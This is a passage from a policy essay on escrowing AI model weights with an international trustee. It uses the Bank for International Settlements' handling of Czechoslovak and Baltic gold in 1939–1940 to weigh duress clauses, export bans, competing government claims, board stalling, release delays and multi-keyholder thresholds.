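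Owners who fall out with each other may also stop supervising the managers. The Bank of England's history describes several attempts to keep the BIS board involved during the war. In October 1939 Fournier, the French governor, suggested occasional meetings of the neutral directors, with the others voting by proxy. Sir Otto Niemeyer talked him out of it. In January 1940 Thomas McKittrick, the new president, offered to ask the directors each month for their written views on questions that would normally go to the board. The British and French directors disapproved, and he dropped the idea. A plan for a committee of the president and two neutral directors failed in 1941 and again in 1942.

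The managers in Basel were therefore largely on their own, as Beyen had been in March 1939. The managers of a trustee with American and Chinese directors could be in the same position during the crisis that made countries want a trustee.

The BIS also relies less on written rules than its defence in 1939 suggested. Outside experts who reviewed it in 2004 called it partly a "club" and praised "the value of discretion and informality" for its work. This informality suits governors who want to talk frankly, but a country waiting for its weights would want to know exactly what the trustee has to do.

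### An occupied beneficiary asks for its weights

An agreement might entitle a country to a model's weights once the supplier has cut the country off for 30 days. If a neighbour occupied the capital after those 30 days had passed, the ministry in charge could send the trustee a request for the weights with genuine signatures.

A trustee following the standards of 1939 would check the signatures and make the transfer. Today's BIS would probably hesitate, particularly if large economies had imposed sanctions on the occupier. But the BIS took two weeks to suspend Russia's central bank in 2022, and it has no published rule on orders given under occupation.

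The BIS's conduct in 1940 suggests that such a trustee might simply do nothing. On 18 July, a month after Soviet troops entered Estonia, the Bank of Estonia informed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it had already told the BIS to transfer its gold. In a memorandum delivered in Moscow on 12 August, the US State Department wrote that the New York Fed had still received no such order from the BIS. The BIS had acted on Prague's order after one full working day, but it had apparently held Estonia's for about three weeks. It may have been quietly refusing, or it may have been in some disarray after moving to a hotel in the Swiss mountains that May in case of an invasion. Either way, the principle that Beyen thought binding in 1939 did not lead the BIS to act quickly.

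Latvia and Lithuania held gold in New York directly, and their orders to transfer it to the Soviet state bank arrived on Saturday, 13 July. The Federal Reserve could not obey at once, because rules dating from 1934 required a Treasury licence for every such transfer. It applied for one on Monday, and the President froze the Baltic states' assets the same day. The State Department later defended such controls as protection against "instructions issued under duress".

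An AI trustee could copy this by requiring an outside body to approve every release, whoever asked for it. The trustee could then pause a release without anyone having to accuse a particular government of signing under threat. The drawback is that the outside body can also abuse its power to approve. A US government licensing power saved the Baltic gold in 1940, but US export controls cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in 2026.

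A duress clause would be narrower. It could suspend a country's requests while foreign troops controlled the officials entitled to make them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a loose precedent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that a country fighting a war cannot validly leave that treaty until the conflict ends. War itself would be a bad trigger for a clause covering AI weights, because a country defending itself might need the model more than ever.

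Even a well-drafted clause would miss some coercion. Czechoslovakia gave up about 13 tonnes of gold because of the Munich agreement, and was negotiating over it months before German troops reached Prague. A clause broad enough to cover such threats would let a depositor challenge almost any request from a weak country with a strong neighbour.

The beneficiary could reduce the problem by naming an official abroad who must confirm each request. Josef Malík, who signed Prague's order, was able to tell the BIS the truth once he reached Paris. If the BIS had needed confirmation from an official already abroad, the occupiers could not have obtained the gold just by controlling the bank in Prague. The drawback is that this one official could block a free government's request, because of a quarrel or just by being hard to reach.

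### A government forbids a release that is due

Suppose the supplier's government bans any transfer of the weights to foreigners, and the ban lasts long enough to meet the release condition. The trustee then owes the beneficiary the weights, but the supplier's government forbids the trustee to send them.

A trustee following the 1939 rules could either send the weights or withhold them, and both would be procedurally neutral. The result would depend on whom the trustee regarded as its customer. If it was the developer, the trustee would follow the developer's instructions, and the developer has to obey its own government. If it was the beneficiary, the trustee would send the weights and treat the ban as outside its responsibility.

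Today's BIS would probably hold the weights and look for a diplomatic solution. This guess is based on its decision to follow sanctions on Russia and its need to do business in dollars. Diplomacy could take a long time. By Michálek's account, American pressure delayed the return of Czechoslovakia's recovered gold until 1982.

Under a better agreement, the depositor's government would license the later release at the time of deposit, and enough of the keys would be held outside its territory for the trustee to act without its cooperation. The agreement would also have to specify what happens if that government withdraws. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI development, partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. An escrow serves a different purpose, but it could also require four months' notice. The trustee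 would keep the weights it already held and receive new versions during those four months, while the beneficiary looked for another supplier.

Clear exit rules do not prevent disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the United States still considers it in violation. A government that wanted its weights back might claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for instance if researchers had found a dangerous ability in the model. International law accepts that argument only within narrow limits, but sometimes the danger would be real.

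This is also why a depositor might refuse to take part. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that agreements to share AI resources depend on whether the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse, and expect this to remain the main obstacle. A government would probably not allow the deposit if it had to give up every means of stopping a release.

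One compromise would let the depositor invoke a safety exception but leave the decision to independent testers, who would judge whether the release would create a danger that freely available models did not already pose. If testers had used a similar standard in June, the US government's objection to Fable 5 might have failed, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. But testers could miss a danger, and the trustee could not take the weights back after releasing them.

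Countries that distrust all such promises have other options. AMC Insights (2026) favours a partnership of democratic states that builds its own models, which would guarantee its members access and give them a say in training. No outside depositor could object, but the partners would have to pay for a competitive model and could still quarrel over it. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests using at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback, and says organisations with critical systems should regularly practise switching to the fallback. An escrow would need the same rehearsals, because a country that has never run the deposited model may be unable to run it in an emergency.

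### Two governments claim the same model

After a coup or an invasion, a government in the capital and another in exile might both demand the weights. These competing claims would give the trustee an ordinary banker's reason to wait, which Beyen did not have in 1939.

The BIS would probably freeze the weights today, as it froze Estonia's gold. Kangro recounts that after the war the BIS called for a general international agreement on the deposits of countries under Soviet occupation. No such agreement was made, because it would have conflicted with the US policy of not recognising the occupation. Estonia's diplomats in New York lobbied for the gold for decades without success.

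Kangro estimates that the gold was worth about as much in 1992 as in 1940, presumably after adjusting for inflation. But within months, a frozen model would fall behind models that anyone could download.

The United States treated Estonia's dollar accounts differently. An April 1941 law let the State Department authorise a diplomat it still recognised to spend frozen money, within a budget the department checked. This kept Estonia's consulate open for decades, but by 1987 the consulate had spent about $2.5 million and had to borrow $185,000 from Latvia's representative.

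Unlike money, a model is not used up when people use it, so a trustee could run it for the divided country's hospitals and tax offices while refusing to give the file to either government. Someone would have to pay for the computers, and each government would object to the other's ministries using them. Still, this seems much better than a freeze, and a trustee holding gold had no equivalent option.

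The trustee needs a rule on which government it will recognise when deciding who can claim the weights file itself. It might deal only with the last government it had accepted before the dispute, until two-thirds of the countries in the agreement accepted another. This rule would keep an invader's new government from claiming the weights quickly, but it would also favour an unpopular ruler over the people who had just overthrown him. The rule alone would not have saved Prague's gold, because the officials who signed the order were those the BIS already knew.

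The voting countries would also have their own interests, as Britain did when it sold the Baltic gold. In March 1992 Britain agreed to transfer about 154,755 ounces (4.8 tonnes) of gold to Estonia's central bank. In return, Estonia had to give up any further claim to the gold that the Bank of England had held for it in 1940 (FCDO 1992).

### Competitors on the board want to wait

In the last case, nobody disputes the beneficiary's right to the weights. But some directors, who come from countries whose AI companies compete with the beneficiary's, want to delay the release.

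In this case, a trustee that acted as the BIS did in 1939 would have released the weights to the beneficiary while the competitors were still objecting. Beyen could act without the board, and Montagu Norman thought it improper for directors to press him for political reasons.

Today's board has firmer control of the managers, which could make things worse in this situation. Five of the 18 directors can insist that a decision be made at a meeting, and the BIS requires only six meetings a year. Unless the chair called an extra one, those five might delay a release for about two months without winning a vote. The code of conduct would not stop them, because it does not require directors to withdraw from a decision.

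Small appointments would also matter more at an AI trustee. The committee that reviews the BIS's computer systems has an American chairman, John Williams of the New York Federal Reserve. This is unremarkable at a bank, but an AI trustee would keep the weights themselves on its computer systems.

The agreement could let the release go ahead on a fixed date unless the board voted to stop it. Directors whose countries had competing developers would not take part in that vote, but it would be hard to decide who counts as a competitor. Most large countries want an AI industry, so a broad test could exclude nearly every director and leave the decision to a handful with little at stake. A narrow test would let some competitors vote. Automatic release would also help an occupier, so a duress clause would have to override it.

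If the trustee published each request as it arrived, stalling would be more embarrassing. A notice on 20 March 1939 would also have helped Prague, because it would have reached London and Paris before the Reichsbank began its swaps. With AI, however, an enemy might learn from a public notice that a country had lost its best model and was waiting for another, and choose that moment to attack its networks. The trustee could notify the member governments at once and the public after the release, though some of those governments would be competitors of the country making the request.

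### Who gains from a delay?

A fixed delay is the simplest protection against a coerced order like Prague's. It gives people time to notice the coercion, and delaying a gold transfer does little harm. With AI weights, though, the delay gives a depositor that wants to break its promise as much time as it gives an occupied country.

The table is based on the earlier assumptions that a closed model is three to six months ahead of the best model anyone can download and that the value of this lead declines evenly.

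| Delay | Example | Three-month lead used up | Six-month lead used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Until the BIS board met in March 1939 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 months | Between board meetings, at six a year | 67% | 33% |
| 4 months | Finke's notice period | 100% | 67% |
| 169 days | From Prague's order to Britain's declaration of war | 100% | 92% |

A ten-day delay might have saved Prague's gold if the governments had used it well, but Britain did not want to annoy Germany in March. Only the longest of these delays would very probably have been enough. If an objection alone could delay a release that long, a depositor could make its own promise nearly worthless by objecting every time.

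The trustee would also struggle to tell the two situations apart. A depositor that wanted to stall would say that the beneficiary's officials were under pressure, and it might offer much the same evidence as an honest critic would have offered in 1939.

Referring the dispute to a court would let someone with no stake in it decide, but courts are slow. Argentina's creditors waited more than six months for the Swiss Federal Court to rule on the country's deposits at the BIS. An emergency judge could issue an interim order within days, but if the only choices were to release the file or freeze it, either order could do the damage that the case was about. A freeze would satisfy the stalling depositor, and a release would give an occupier a permanent copy.

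The trustee could avoid that choice by running the model for the beneficiary while the court decided who should have the file. A depositor would then gain little by stalling. If the court found duress, the trustee could cut off access, and the occupier would have had some use of the model but no copy of it. This looks like the best answer to the problem of delay, although it is untested. The trustee would need data centres that the depositor's government could not shut down, and would have to keep the safeguards in place. Some occupiers could still do harm with even a week's use.

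### Would five keyholders be safer than one?

Splitting the key among several institutions means that no single manager can release the weights, as Beyen could release the gold. Suppose there are five keyholders, any three of whom can decrypt the file, and that each would obey a wrongful order with a probability of 10%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them obey is:

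Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00810

Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045

All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Total ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

That is far better than the 10% risk with a single keyholder. Now add a 5% chance that something causes all five to err together, such as a shared legal theory or pressure from a common ally:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%

The risk is more than six times as high, and most of it comes from the shared error. Requiring more keyholders to agree barely reduces this part of the risk, and it makes rightful releases less reliable. The last column below assumes that each keyholder independently fails to act on a proper request 10% of the time.

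| Keyholders who must agree | Wrongful release, independent errors | Wrongful release, with a 5% shared error | Rightful release fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and no one knows the real ones. But the events of 1939 look much more like one shared error than several independent ones. The BIS and the Bank of England could each have held up the transfer, but both followed the principle that a bank obeys its account holder without asking why. Adding a third institution that followed the same principle would probably have changed nothing.

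Not everyone made this error. Roger Auboin, the general manager, reportedly wanted to wait, and Fournier asked for a delay. If these two Frenchmen had held keys along with Beyen, Norman and the German manager, Paul Hechler, three of the five would have released the gold, judging by what each is thought to have wanted. Three keys would then have been too low a threshold to stop the transfer, and four would have been enough. This is speculation, and Fournier was reluctant to act without Norman. But it suggests that the choice of keyholders matters at least as much as their number. A court, a university and a central bank might make different mistakes, though some of these institutions would be worse than a bank at guarding a key.

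The Baltic gold gives some support to this idea. In 1940 at least five institutions held gold for the Baltic states: the BIS and the central banks of Sweden, Britain, France and the United States. Only Sweden's is known to have given any of it to the Soviet Union. The others were not fully independent either, since Britain and the United States both opposed the annexation. But the Swedish central bank's decision did not determine what the rest would do.

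Each of the five custodians could lose only the gold in its own vault. If the Baltic states had instead left each custodian a complete, readable copy of an AI model, the Soviet Union would have needed only the Stockholm copy to obtain the whole model.
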